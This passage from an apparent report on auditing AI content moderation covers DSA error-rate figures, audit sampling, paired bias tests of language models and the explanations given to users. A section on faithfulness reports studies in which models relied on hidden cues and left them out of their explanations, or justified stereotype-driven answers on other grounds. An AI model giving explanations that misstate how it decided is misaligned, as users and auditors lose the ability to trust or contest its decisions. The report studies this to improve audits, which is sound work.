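share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the number of mistakes per post, and the expression in square brackets is the number of mistakes per violating post. For the invented example, the formula gives 0.0024 ÷ 0.24, or 1%, which is correct. The results for real platforms are approximate because some platforms rounded their figures heavily.

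Violating posts are rare in an ordinary feed, so the low shares for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube are plausible for a sample of everything users post. The shares for TikTok, X and Pinterest are too high for such a sample, and these platforms apparently measured their systems on posts they had already removed or that were already under suspicion. Recall on such a set leaves out every violation that nobody noticed, which is what outsiders most want to know about.

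The clearest case is TikTok, whose recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of its removals made by automated systems, a figure Social Media Today took from the same report. If TikTok used the one number for the other, its "recall" measures how much of the removal work software did, not how many violations stayed up. Facebook is then at least as likely to have reported a more demanding measure as to have missed more violations, though someone comparing the table's rows would conclude that TikTok catches nearly all violations and Facebook only half.

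By YouTube's own figures, its automated systems had an accuracy of 98.92% but caught only 0.15% of violating user content, a measure known as recall. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places, so the accuracy figure reveals little about how well the systems detect violations. YouTube may have counted only removals made without human involvement, which would explain the low recall. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube had filed ranges where the template asks for single values, so its figures need more caution than most.

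Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used different samples for different measures. Snap released a second version of its report, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April 2026, so anyone who quotes the figures should state the version.

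The breakdown by language was also poor. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, although several languages can be common in one country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn reported by language and in another that it reported by country.

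The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the common template as a way to compare platforms. This is reasonable for counts of decisions, which are the examples it gives, but error rates are harder to compare because platforms have reported different quantities in the same columns.

Even figures with the same name from the same company can differ in scope. Facebook's 96% precision in the EU report covers automated moderation, whereas the "more than 90%" Meta announced for the third quarter covers all removals worldwide. Meta does not say in that announcement who judges whether a removal was correct, or whether that person knows the original decision.

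The standard for judging correctness can change. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which led them to label the samples differently. Since recall depends on how many violations reviewers find, such a change can lower a platform's measured recall even if the moderation system stays the same.

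Meta's test claims for its new language models are even harder to interpret, because most are comparisons without a starting point. For example, Meta claims that the new systems found twice as many violations involving adult sexual solicitation and made over 60% fewer mistakes than its review teams. Suppose the review teams had found 1,000 violations and made 100 mistaken removals. The new systems would then have found 2,000 and made fewer than 40 mistakes, so precision would have risen from 91% to at least 98%. If the teams had made 1,000 mistaken removals, precision would have risen from 50% to at least 83%, and up to one removal in six would still be wrong. Meta also did not say whether "mistakes" include violations that the systems missed. The internal test results that the Financial Times reported have the same problem. These results may well show an improvement over the old arrangement,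 but nobody can calculate the new error rate from them.

### Why overturned appeals misstate error

Platforms already know how many removals they reverse after a complaint, so this is the easiest error figure for them to publish. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) called the outcomes of user appeals the "relevant measure" of the company's automated moderation. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report October to December 2023* explicitly defined accuracy as the proportion of videos and advertisements for which the original decision stood, and error as the proportion for which it was overturned. It reported 98.6% accuracy and 1.4% error.

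Under this definition, a wrong removal counts as correct if the user never complains. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that not every innocent user appeals, and that willingness to appeal varies considerably between people and groups. In the example with 8,000 removals, suppose 10% of the 200 users whose content was wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the other 7,800 do. The platform receives 20 justified appeals and 156 unjustified ones, and decides them all correctly. It can report that it overturned 0.25% of its removals (20 of 8,000), while a critic can report that 11% of appeals succeeded (20 of 176). The true error rate is 2.5% (200 of 8,000), which is ten times the platform's figure and less than a quarter of the critic's.

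The European Commission found that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Those roughly 50 million reversals are a serious matter for the users concerned and for the right to appeal. But the 30% figure covers only appealed decisions, so it does not show what share of all decisions were wrong.

Appeals are more useful as a warning signal. Davy describes how Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more permitted content, though nobody could calculate how much more. In 2019, an expert panel commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish its reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy.

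TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2%. Half a year later, the figure in the new format was 91.8%. The company's moderation may have become worse, but a change in the definition of accuracy could also have caused the drop.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. If precision was still 97.6%, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in those six months.

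### How an auditor obtains a trustworthy figure

An outsider cannot calculate an error rate from the EU's public database of statements of reasons. Its entries describe decisions but don't include the posts or any way to find them, so an outsider cannot check whether the decisions were right. The database is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with the platforms' own reports and found that it held 0.17 million entries for actions YouTube took on its own initiative under its terms, while YouTube reported 29.95 million. An auditor therefore needs the platform's internal log of every decision and should check that the log's total matches the published total before drawing a sample.

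For precision, the auditor draws removed posts at random. The number needed depends on the expected error rate (p) and on the acceptable margin (d). At the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To estimate an error rate like TikTok's 2.4% to within one percentage point, the auditor would need a sample of 3.84 × 0.024 × 0.976 ÷ 0.0001, or about 900 removals. If 2.4% of the sample were wrong, the auditor could say that the true rate probably lies between 1.4% and 3.4%. The margin grows if the error rate is higher than expected. In a language where 10% of removals are wrong, a sample of 900 gives a margin of about two points.

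Each language needs its own sample of this size. A random sample of 900 removals from the whole EU might contain only a handful of posts in Maltese, so an auditor who wants the same margin of error for all 24 official languages needs about 21,600 removals. If three people each spend two minutes judging every post, the work takes 2,160 hours, slightly more than one person working full-time for a year. A very large platform can afford that. Error rates for each policy also need separate samples, because spam can make up most removals and leave too few cases of hate speech to measure. Sampling every combination of language and policy would be expensive, so the auditor may have to concentrate on those where mistakes are most likely or most harmful.

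Recall is harder to measure. In the original example, 992,000 posts stay up and 2,200 of them, or 0.22%, are violations. A random sample of 900 of these posts would contain about two violations. The auditor would need to sample about 34,000 posts to estimate that share to within 0.05 percentage points, and even then would know only that recall is between about 74% and 82%.

An auditor can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, for instance among posts that users reported or that the system scored just below the cut-off. The auditor then has to weight each sampled post by the number of posts it represents. If the auditor samples one in 10 high-scoring posts and one in 10,000 low-scoring ones, a violation from the second group represents a thousand times as many posts as one from the first. The auditor cannot leave out the low-scoring posts, because they include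 the violations the system missed entirely, such as insults in a dialect it handles badly.

The people who judge the sample should see the post, the surrounding conversation and the policy in force on the day of the decision. They should not see the model's label or explanation, since a fluent explanation may persuade them. Mixing removed posts with posts left up also helps, because it makes the platform's decision on each post harder to guess.

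Reviewers make mistakes too, and even a few can distort the measured error rate when the system's true error rate is low. Suppose 2.4% of removals are wrong and a single reviewer misjudges 2% of posts. The reviewer will wrongly object to 2% of the correct removals and miss 2% of the wrong ones, so the measured error rate will be 4.3%, nearly double the true one. If three reviewers judge each post and the majority decides, the measured rate falls to 2.5%, provided their mistakes are independent.

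That condition often fails for abusive language. Kath and colleagues describe research in which people agreed only moderately on whether implicitly toxic statements were harmful, and their judgements varied with their psychological traits. Using another language model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but it brings its own bias. Kath and colleagues cite a comparison of older models in which some, including Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive and others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too many. A reviewing model with the same bias as the model it checks will confirm that model's mistakes. An auditor who uses a model to check decisions should first measure its error rate against human judgements in each language.

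### Cases without an agreed answer

Huang objects to the emphasis on accuracy altogether. An accuracy figure presupposes a correct answer, but in moderation the only standard is the judgement of other people, who may disagree. Huang compares moderation with the work of the United States Supreme Court, which decided 43 free speech cases in the twenty years to June 2024. At least one judge dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided five to four. Since even the country's most senior judges often disagree about what speech the law protects, a panel of reviewers cannot supply the "ground truth" for disputed content such as a joke about religion.

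Huang concludes that accuracy is irrelevant to hard cases. These cases involve complicated facts, vague rules or conflicts between values on which reasonable people differ, such as when to allow nudity in news photographs. Huang argues that the legitimacy of such decisions depends on good reasons and on letting users take part, and that a uniform standard would impose one set of values on people from many cultures. Huang therefore thinks researchers who try to raise accuracy by another point are working on the wrong problem. Huang sees more promise in using language models to separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions and find context for human reviewers.

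The comparison with the Supreme Court overstates how common disagreement is, because that court selects disputes that lower courts could not settle, whereas a platform decides every post, including many copies of the same scam. Huang accepts this and describes easy cases as the dominant majority. Huang's framework requires decisions in these cases to be accurate, fast and transparent. The argument is therefore a reason to limit what an accuracy figure is said to measure, but platforms still have a duty to measure accuracy on easy cases. Those cases also produce many of the wrongful removals, such as when a bug deletes holiday photographs and reviewers agree that the platform made a mistake.

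Some of the disagreement is also about the policy rather than how to apply it. People who may never agree on whether a platform should forbid nudity can often agree on whether a photograph breaks a rule against it. An auditor can therefore measure whether decisions follow the policy without judging whether the policy is good. This doesn't work when the rule is vague. If a policy forbids "dehumanising" comparisons without defining them, two careful reviewers can reach opposite decisions about the same post.

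The practical difficulty is deciding which cases are hard. Huang offers criteria but no clear line. A platform that sorted the cases itself could classify embarrassing mistakes as hard and exclude them from its error rate. Facebook has arguably used ambiguity as an excuse before. When the 2019 expert panel asked it to publish precision and recall, the company answered that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although Davy notes that it was already using these measures internally. It published its first precision figures more than six years later.

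Disagreement among independent reviewers is a better test, because the platform does not control it. Suppose three reviewers judge 900 removals. They all agree on 840 and judge 15 of those wrong, which gives an error rate of 1.8% for clear cases. They are divided on the other 60. The overall error rate is 1.7% if the platform was right about all 60 and 8.3% if it was wrong about all of them. An auditor can publish that range together with the rate for clear cases, whereas deciding the 60 disputed posts by majority vote would hide the disagreement.

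Three reviewers with the same background may share a blind spot, so their agreement doesn't prove that a case is easy. Huang makes a similar point about courts, where judges sometimes suppress their differences to present a single view. Reviewers should therefore include people who know the community in which the post appeared.

If a platform sends its language model mainly sarcasm, quoted slurs and veiled threats, and leaves other posts to older classifiers, reviewers may disagree with each other about a third of the model's decisions, even if they rarely disagree about the platform's removals as a whole. An error rate for the whole system then mostly reflects the older classifiers. The auditor therefore needs a separate sample of the language model's decisions and has to report both how often the reviewers disagreed and how often they found the model wrong.

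## Consistency and equal treatment across groups, languages and models

A moderation system with a low error rate can still make most of its mistakes on posts about one group or in one language. Critics often call such a system inconsistent, but that word covers several different faults, and an auditor needs a separate test for each. This section uses three terms:

- Repeatability: the system makes the same decision when it receives the same post again under the same settings.
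- Equal treatment: the system makes the same decision about posts that differ only in a feature the policy treats as irrelevant, such as which religion an insult targets.
- Agreement between models: different models make the same decision about the same post under the same policy.

Suppose a policy protects all religions. A system that always removes "I can't stand Muslims" but always leaves up "I can't stand Christians" is repeatable, but it doesn't treat the two religions equally. A system that removed half of all such insults at random would treat the religions equally on average without being repeatable. If two suppliers' models both overlooked insults to Christians, they would agree with each other while treating Christians unequally.

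Repeatability is the easiest to test. The auditor submits, say, 1,000 posts ten times each and reports the share of posts on which the decision changed at least once. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero removes most of this variation. Santos (2026) points out that accuracy figures do not reveal these changes and describes "micro-consistency", a measure applied to each test case separately.

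A moderation system can give consistent results and still perform badly. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent 100 hateful messages to AutoMod, the automated chat filter of the live-streaming platform Twitch, and AutoMod blocked 35 of them. When they mixed the same messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful messages.

### When identical treatment is wrong

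Equal treatment depends on which differences are relevant under the policy. Under the categories in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), hateful content about a religion is "hate", while similar content about chess players is "harassment", so a model that gave both the same label would misapply the policy.

How a moderation model should treat a post containing a slur may depend on who wrote it rather than on its wording, because members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) distinguishes pride reclamation, in which the speaker presents the word as an acceptable name for the group, from insular reclamation, in which members use it as a sign of camaraderie although it remains unacceptable as a name. The study asked annotators from the groups concerned whether a moderation model should report a post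 if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. A platform usually doesn't know whether the author belongs to the group, and guessing someone's race or sexuality from a profile would create other problems.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models and Perspective API, an older service that scores comments for toxicity, on 300 posts from that study. They measured agreement with the majority of community annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs, and nearly all scored below zero for the n-word. WildGuard, a model designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate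 than all but two of the systems, both of which had extra definitions in their prompts.

Some of this disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt contained only a definition of the task. Better definitions helped some models. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its violation scores for reclaimed posts fell by 0.13 on average, but those for derogatory posts also fell, by 0.06, so the model could miss more real abuse.

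Models can also mistake counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, for hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that the model MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 test sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations noted that the words were quoted but still counted them as hateful. The mistakes were spread evenly across groups, so the model would pass a test of equal treatment while silencing people who object to abuse.

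Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense or as terms of endearment if the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues took 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model use them in harmless sentences, such as educational ones. Twitch's AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. An auditor therefore also needs pairs of sentences that use the same slur for different purposes, and the system should make a different decision for each.

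### The paired test

To test equal treatment, an auditor changes one feature of a post and keeps the rest:

1. Choose sentences and decide what the policy requires for each. Wang and Song used 421 templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detection. Of these, 325 were hateful and 96 were not.
2. Produce versions that differ only in the group named. Wang and Song used women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. To test a dialect, have its speakers rewrite each message without changing what it means.
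3. Ask people who know the groups or dialects to check that each swap has left the meaning intact, and discard the pairs in which it has not.
4. Run every version through the whole moderation system under the same settings, several times, so that random variation does not look like bias.
5. Compare the decisions within each template, separately for hateful and harmless sentences.
6. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

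For step 5, Wang and Song calculate each group's excess error:

excess error = average over all templates of (error for this group − average error for the other groups)

Each decision has an error of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For example, the model Hy4 Preview missed about 30 of the 325 hateful sentences (more than 9%) when they were about women, but less than 2% when the same sentences were about other groups. Its excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points.

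Step 6 matters because an auditor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. In an invented example, a system treats the two versions differently in 40 of 500 pairs. It removes only the version about Muslims in 30 of those pairs and only the version about Christians in the other 10. If the system treated both religions alike, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment if the auditor made only this one comparison.

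Seven groups, four models and two kinds of error make 56 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about three would look significant even if no model were biased. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.09%. The split of 30 to 10 would then no longer be statistically significant. The correction is strict with this many comparisons, so an auditor should choose the most important groups before seeing any results.

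Wang and Song give a separate 95% interval for each of their 56 comparisons. Hy4's gap for women is large enough that it would probably remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged harmless sentences about Black people 3.6 points more often than the same sentences about others, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With so many comparisons, a gap like this could easily be due to chance.

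### Audits of commercial services and Twitch

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to five commercial services: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, and services from Google and Microsoft. They measured error rates on four collections of labelled posts, ran a paired test and analysed which words raised or lowered each score.

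The services made opposite mistakes on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of mostly implied insults. Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful statements and Amazon's service missed 52%. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half of them were hateful. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers often doubted ToxiGen's labels when they checked a sample by hand.

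For the paired test, Hartmann and colleagues swapped each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a word for the corresponding dominant group, which gave about 35,000 sentence pairs. All five services gave higher hate scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, but "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05, so a test that uses a single word per group can mislead. In most samples, sentences about Latinx people scored lower than the same sentences about white people, which may mean that the services overlook abuse against Latinx people.

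Google's results show why an auditor needs both paired tests and ordinary error rates. Its service wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Muslims, but swapping the group's name made little difference. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the mistakes. A paired test that changes only the word "Muslim" cannot detect this problem, even though Muslim users still lose their posts.

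In Wang and Song's full test, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

For the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues opened private streams and had bots post more than 107,000 comments. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments, and about 7% of those in the two collections of implied hate. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur, AutoMod caught all of them. The fault lies in missing the original messages, which were already hateful. The change of decision is not a fault in itself, because a slur does make a message worse.

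Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning but does not say that it uses a large language model. Seven open-weight language models, given Twitch's guidelines in their prompts, each caught more than 70% of the hateful messages in a comparison set, while AutoMod caught 24%. Language models can therefore recognise hate without slurs much better than AutoMod, but better overall detection does not guarantee equal treatment.

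### Unequal treatment in current models

Wang and Song tested four models in late September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four did well by the usual standard, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless ones let through. They scored between 95.3% and 96.6%. But Hy4 had a gap of 8.3 points for women, DeepSeek 4.4 points and GLM 1.6 points. MiniMax, which had the lowest balanced accuracy, missed only two hateful sentences about women.

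Hy4 classified a sentence expressing disdain for "these trans people" as hate speech against a group, but called the same sentence about "these women" strong personal dislike. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed only or mainly the version about women. In 22 of these, its explanation for that version either stated that the sentence did not attack a group or treated it as a personal matter, while its explanation for at least one other group named the protected characteristic.

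Part of the gap could arise because some swaps change the meaning. "I really can't stand women like you" may well come from a quarrel between two people, whereas "trans people like you" draws more attention to the group. That difference does not explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly concerns women in general.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes could be due to chance. Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition does not mention immigration status. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt should therefore test the groups it left out as well as those it named.

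Human review may not catch these mistakes. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to people would not review most of them.

Suppliers also train their models on sentences much like those in the tests. OpenAI describes filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with the names of groups to make hateful examples, and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones. It says this reduced bias "to some degree" and that some may remain. A model trained this way could do better on published templates than on real posts, so an auditor should also test it on unpublished sentences and posts from the platform itself.

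### Less-resourced languages

All of these audits used English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on other languages and concludes that most are barely served, because developers train multilingual models on far more English than any other language. It describes AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, and reports that models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. Those results predate the current models, so they show where to look for gaps but not how large they are today. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis, 2026) still lists scarce data and unfair systems among the main obstacles in smaller languages.

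Suppliers' claims don't fill this gap. OpenAI's document reports better accuracy "across forty languages" than the previous model, but gives no figure for any of them. Accuracy could improve on average while staying the same or even falling in some languages.

Translating an English test is not enough for an audit, because slurs and stereotypes differ between languages and, in a language with grammatical gender, changing the group named in a sentence may require changing many other words. Native-speaking experts wrote the hateful and harmless cases for Multilingual HateCheck, which covers ten languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides similar tests for less-resourced languages of Southeast Asia. Even native speakers may not be enough where a minority shares the majority's language. According to *Mod-Guide* (2026), multilingual models do well on explicit hate speech but often struggle with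 insults that depend on cultural knowledge. Its remedy is to give the model relevant material collected from the minority communities.

Many people also mix languages in one post or write one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* finds that most safety evaluations contain no such text. The EU requires a breakdown only by official language, so a platform could report on all 24 and disclose nothing about posts in Turkish or Arabic, which millions of EU residents speak.

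### Choosing a model is a policy choice

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral; the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3; and Perspective API. They built more than 1.3 million English sentences from interchangeable parts. Each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, and the rest were neutral or positive.

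Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was just as wide for some individual groups. Sentences attacking "woke people" scored 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's, and those attacking Christians scored between 0.59 and 0.97. Whether a sentence is flagged also depends on the cut-off each supplier sets. OpenAI's was about 0.40 and Mistral's about 0.63, so a sentence scoring 0.5 on both services would be flagged only by OpenAI's.

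The systems also differed on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's service gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude treats the slur as hateful in itself, while OpenAI's service gives more weight to the friendly sentence around it, so neither result is necessarily a malfunction. A platform that picks one of these systems is also deciding whether such posts stay up, even if nobody there has discussed it.

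Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech. A written policy should make models agree more, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* suggests that newer models agree fairly well when the prompt includes one. On moderated posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Making the instructions more or less detailed left 95–96% of each model's decisions unchanged. But when Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules, so they were applying the same policy differently.

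Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same posts. Suppose each is wrong about 3% of posts, but never about the same ones. They then disagree on 6% of posts, so a platform that makes a million decisions a day would change 60,000 of them by switching models. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is removed depends less on the platform's stated policy than on which vendor it uses.

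A platform should therefore approve a new model the same way it approves a new rule. It should record which models and versions it compared, the prompt and thresholds it used, the results for each group and language, and why it chose one model over the others. It should also have people judge a sample of the posts the models disagreed on.

Letting several models vote does not remove the need for this choice. Wang and Song's four models were all wrong about the same 26 HateCheck sentences, so a vote would have been wrong about them too. If the models had made their mistakes independently, they would all have been wrong about roughly three. Of the 26 sentences, 24 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which the models classified as hate speech but HateCheck's definition excludes.

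Nor can a platform rely on published comparisons, since many of them cover systems that their suppliers have replaced.

| Audit | Systems tested | How current the results are |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Five commercial services in 2024 | OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024; Perspective API closes at the end of 2026 |
| Shukla and colleagues | Twitch's AutoMod, December 2024 to January 2025 | Twitch was already testing a newer filter that learns from moderators' actions |
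| Fasching and Lelkes | Seven systems, published in July 2025 | Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3; OpenAI's document of June 2026 still describes its 2024 moderation model |
| Chance and Chang | Eight models and Perspective API, published in November 2026 | Mostly older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 |
| Wang and Song | Four models in September 2026 | Current models, all from Chinese developers and tested only in English |

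Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service, so platforms that still use the API must choose a replacement by 31 December 2026.

Testing every candidate for every group takes many queries, but an auditor can reduce the number. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two approximations of the tested model. Both fit its answers so far, but one has the largest possible gap between groups and the other has the smallest. They then query the tested model on the posts where the two approximations differ most. On a hate speech model that they had deliberately biased, they needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, against 5,956 with stratified sampling. The reduction was smaller on a commercial model that guessed people's professions from biographies, where they needed 340 queries instead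 of 1,748.

### Human moderators also disagree

Platforms can reply that human reviewers disagree too, so it is unfair to demand consistency from models. People certainly do disagree. In *Lost in Moderation*, two of the researchers independently sorted the services' mistakes into categories, after they had practised together and refined the definitions. Their kappa was 0.61 for wrongly flagged posts and 0.59 for missed ones, leaving out cases that either of them found unclear. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.6 means agreement on 80% of cases:

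kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Professional moderators might agree more often, because deciding whether to remove a post is easier than choosing among many categories, but they also have less time. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, draws on research that regards such disagreement as often inherent in the material rather than a result of carelessness.

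The objection is a good answer to anyone who expects every model to make the same decision on every post. Gwet's AC1 and kappa are different measures, but an AC1 of 0.78 between two current models is no reason to think models disagree more than people do.

The fact that human reviewers also make mistakes is a weaker answer when a model fails a paired test. If a thousand reviewers each misjudge different posts, their mistakes partly cancel out across groups, and a user who appeals may get a reviewer with a different view. A single model that treats women unequally does so across all the posts it handles, and may do so again on appeal. Human reviewers can also share a bias. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which people's judgements varied with their background and group membership, while models' biases came from their training data and the goals their developers had set.

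A platform that wants to replace reviewers with a model can test which treats groups more equally by giving both the same paired sentences. Each reviewer should see only one version of a sentence, since anyone who saw both would notice the purpose of the test. If the reviewers' error rate is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the model's is 8 points higher, the model still treats women unequally, but somewhat less so than the reviewers do.

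## Reasons given to users and the chance to contest a decision

A platform can explain a removal in two ways. A justification names the rule that the post broke and shows how the rule applies. A causal explanation identifies the factors that made the system remove the post, meaning those that would have changed the decision if they had been different.

In the train example, a user repeats a slur to complain about the stranger who shouted it. "The comment contains a slur and does not condemn its use" is a justification, though a doubtful one. "The software cut off the post the comment replied to, so the model received only the slur" is a causal explanation. The user needs the justification to argue that the exception for condemnation applies, while an auditor needs the causal explanation because the same fault will affect other comments.

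A justification can be correct even if the system works badly. Suppose a model removes a genuine death threat mainly because the post mentions Islam. The notice correctly cites the rule against threats, but the system will also remove harmless posts about Islam. A notice can also give the true cause of a removal without identifying the rule, as in "The score of 0.97 exceeded the cut-off of 0.95."

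Human moderators and judges also give reasons that may differ from their actual reasons. This difference often does not matter in a single appeal, because a post that broke the rule was rightly removed however the system reached its decision. But it can mislead an auditor who uses explanations to predict how the system will treat other posts.

### How a model can justify a decision without describing it

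A language model writes an explanation one word at a time, as a likely continuation of the text before it. That text includes the policy, the post and often the label the model has already given. This process does not guarantee that the explanation matches the computations that produced the label.

The gap is widest when a model explains a decision it did not make. Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* describes research in which a model was given other moderators' decisions and the relevant rules, and wrote good explanations for them. The paper recommends this method to save moderators' time. But such an explanation cannot show why an older classifier flagged a post, because the model has no access to the classifier's workings.

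An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model decided. To test this, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that should not matter, such as a remark that the user favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two such studies. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also seldom mentioned cues that had clearly influenced them. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues also found that models gave answers driven by stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

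None of these experiments involved moderation, and the results depend on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, although that study tested only one type of hint on one set of exam questions.

The paired test from the previous section can serve the same purpose in moderation. When Hy4 Preview dismissed an attack on women as personal dislike, its explanation could look reasonable on its own. Only comparison with other groups showed that the group named in the sentence had changed the decision.

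Asking the model directly is less useful. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. The models gave stock answers about safety that seldom mentioned the people or things in the comment. The researchers then had each model imagine a situation behind every comment it had wrongly flagged, and looked for recurring topics in those situations.

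Some explanations contradict the decision. In an example from *SMARTER* (2025), a Llama model wrote in its explanation that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled the post "Normal". A platform can catch such contradictions by automatically checking whether the explanation supports the label.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models' answers are consistent with the reasons they give. They asked three Llama models and a Ministral model whether a text was toxic and why. If a model called the text toxic, they presented its reasons one at a time and asked whether each was enough to make the text toxic. For example, a single threat is enough, so a model that gives this reason should answer yes. The models generally did poorly. Current models may do better, but a model could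 also pass this test by giving consistent reasons that have nothing to do with how it decided.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can change between identical runs. An auditor who adds a hint to the input should therefore run it several times with the hint and several times without, as in a paired test.

### Correct reasons can be incomplete

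If a post contains both a slur and somebody's home address, but the notice mentions only the slur, the user may delete the slur, repost the text and have it removed again. The user may also appeal, successfully defend the slur as a quotation, and still lose because of the address.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether changing everything a model's explanation cited would reverse a refusal. The study covered 20 models that explained refusals under access-control rules and US benefit rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Gemma 4 mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would be refused again. When a refusal had several grounds and the explanation fully stated at least one, changing everything it cited would still not have reversed the refusal in 37% of cases.

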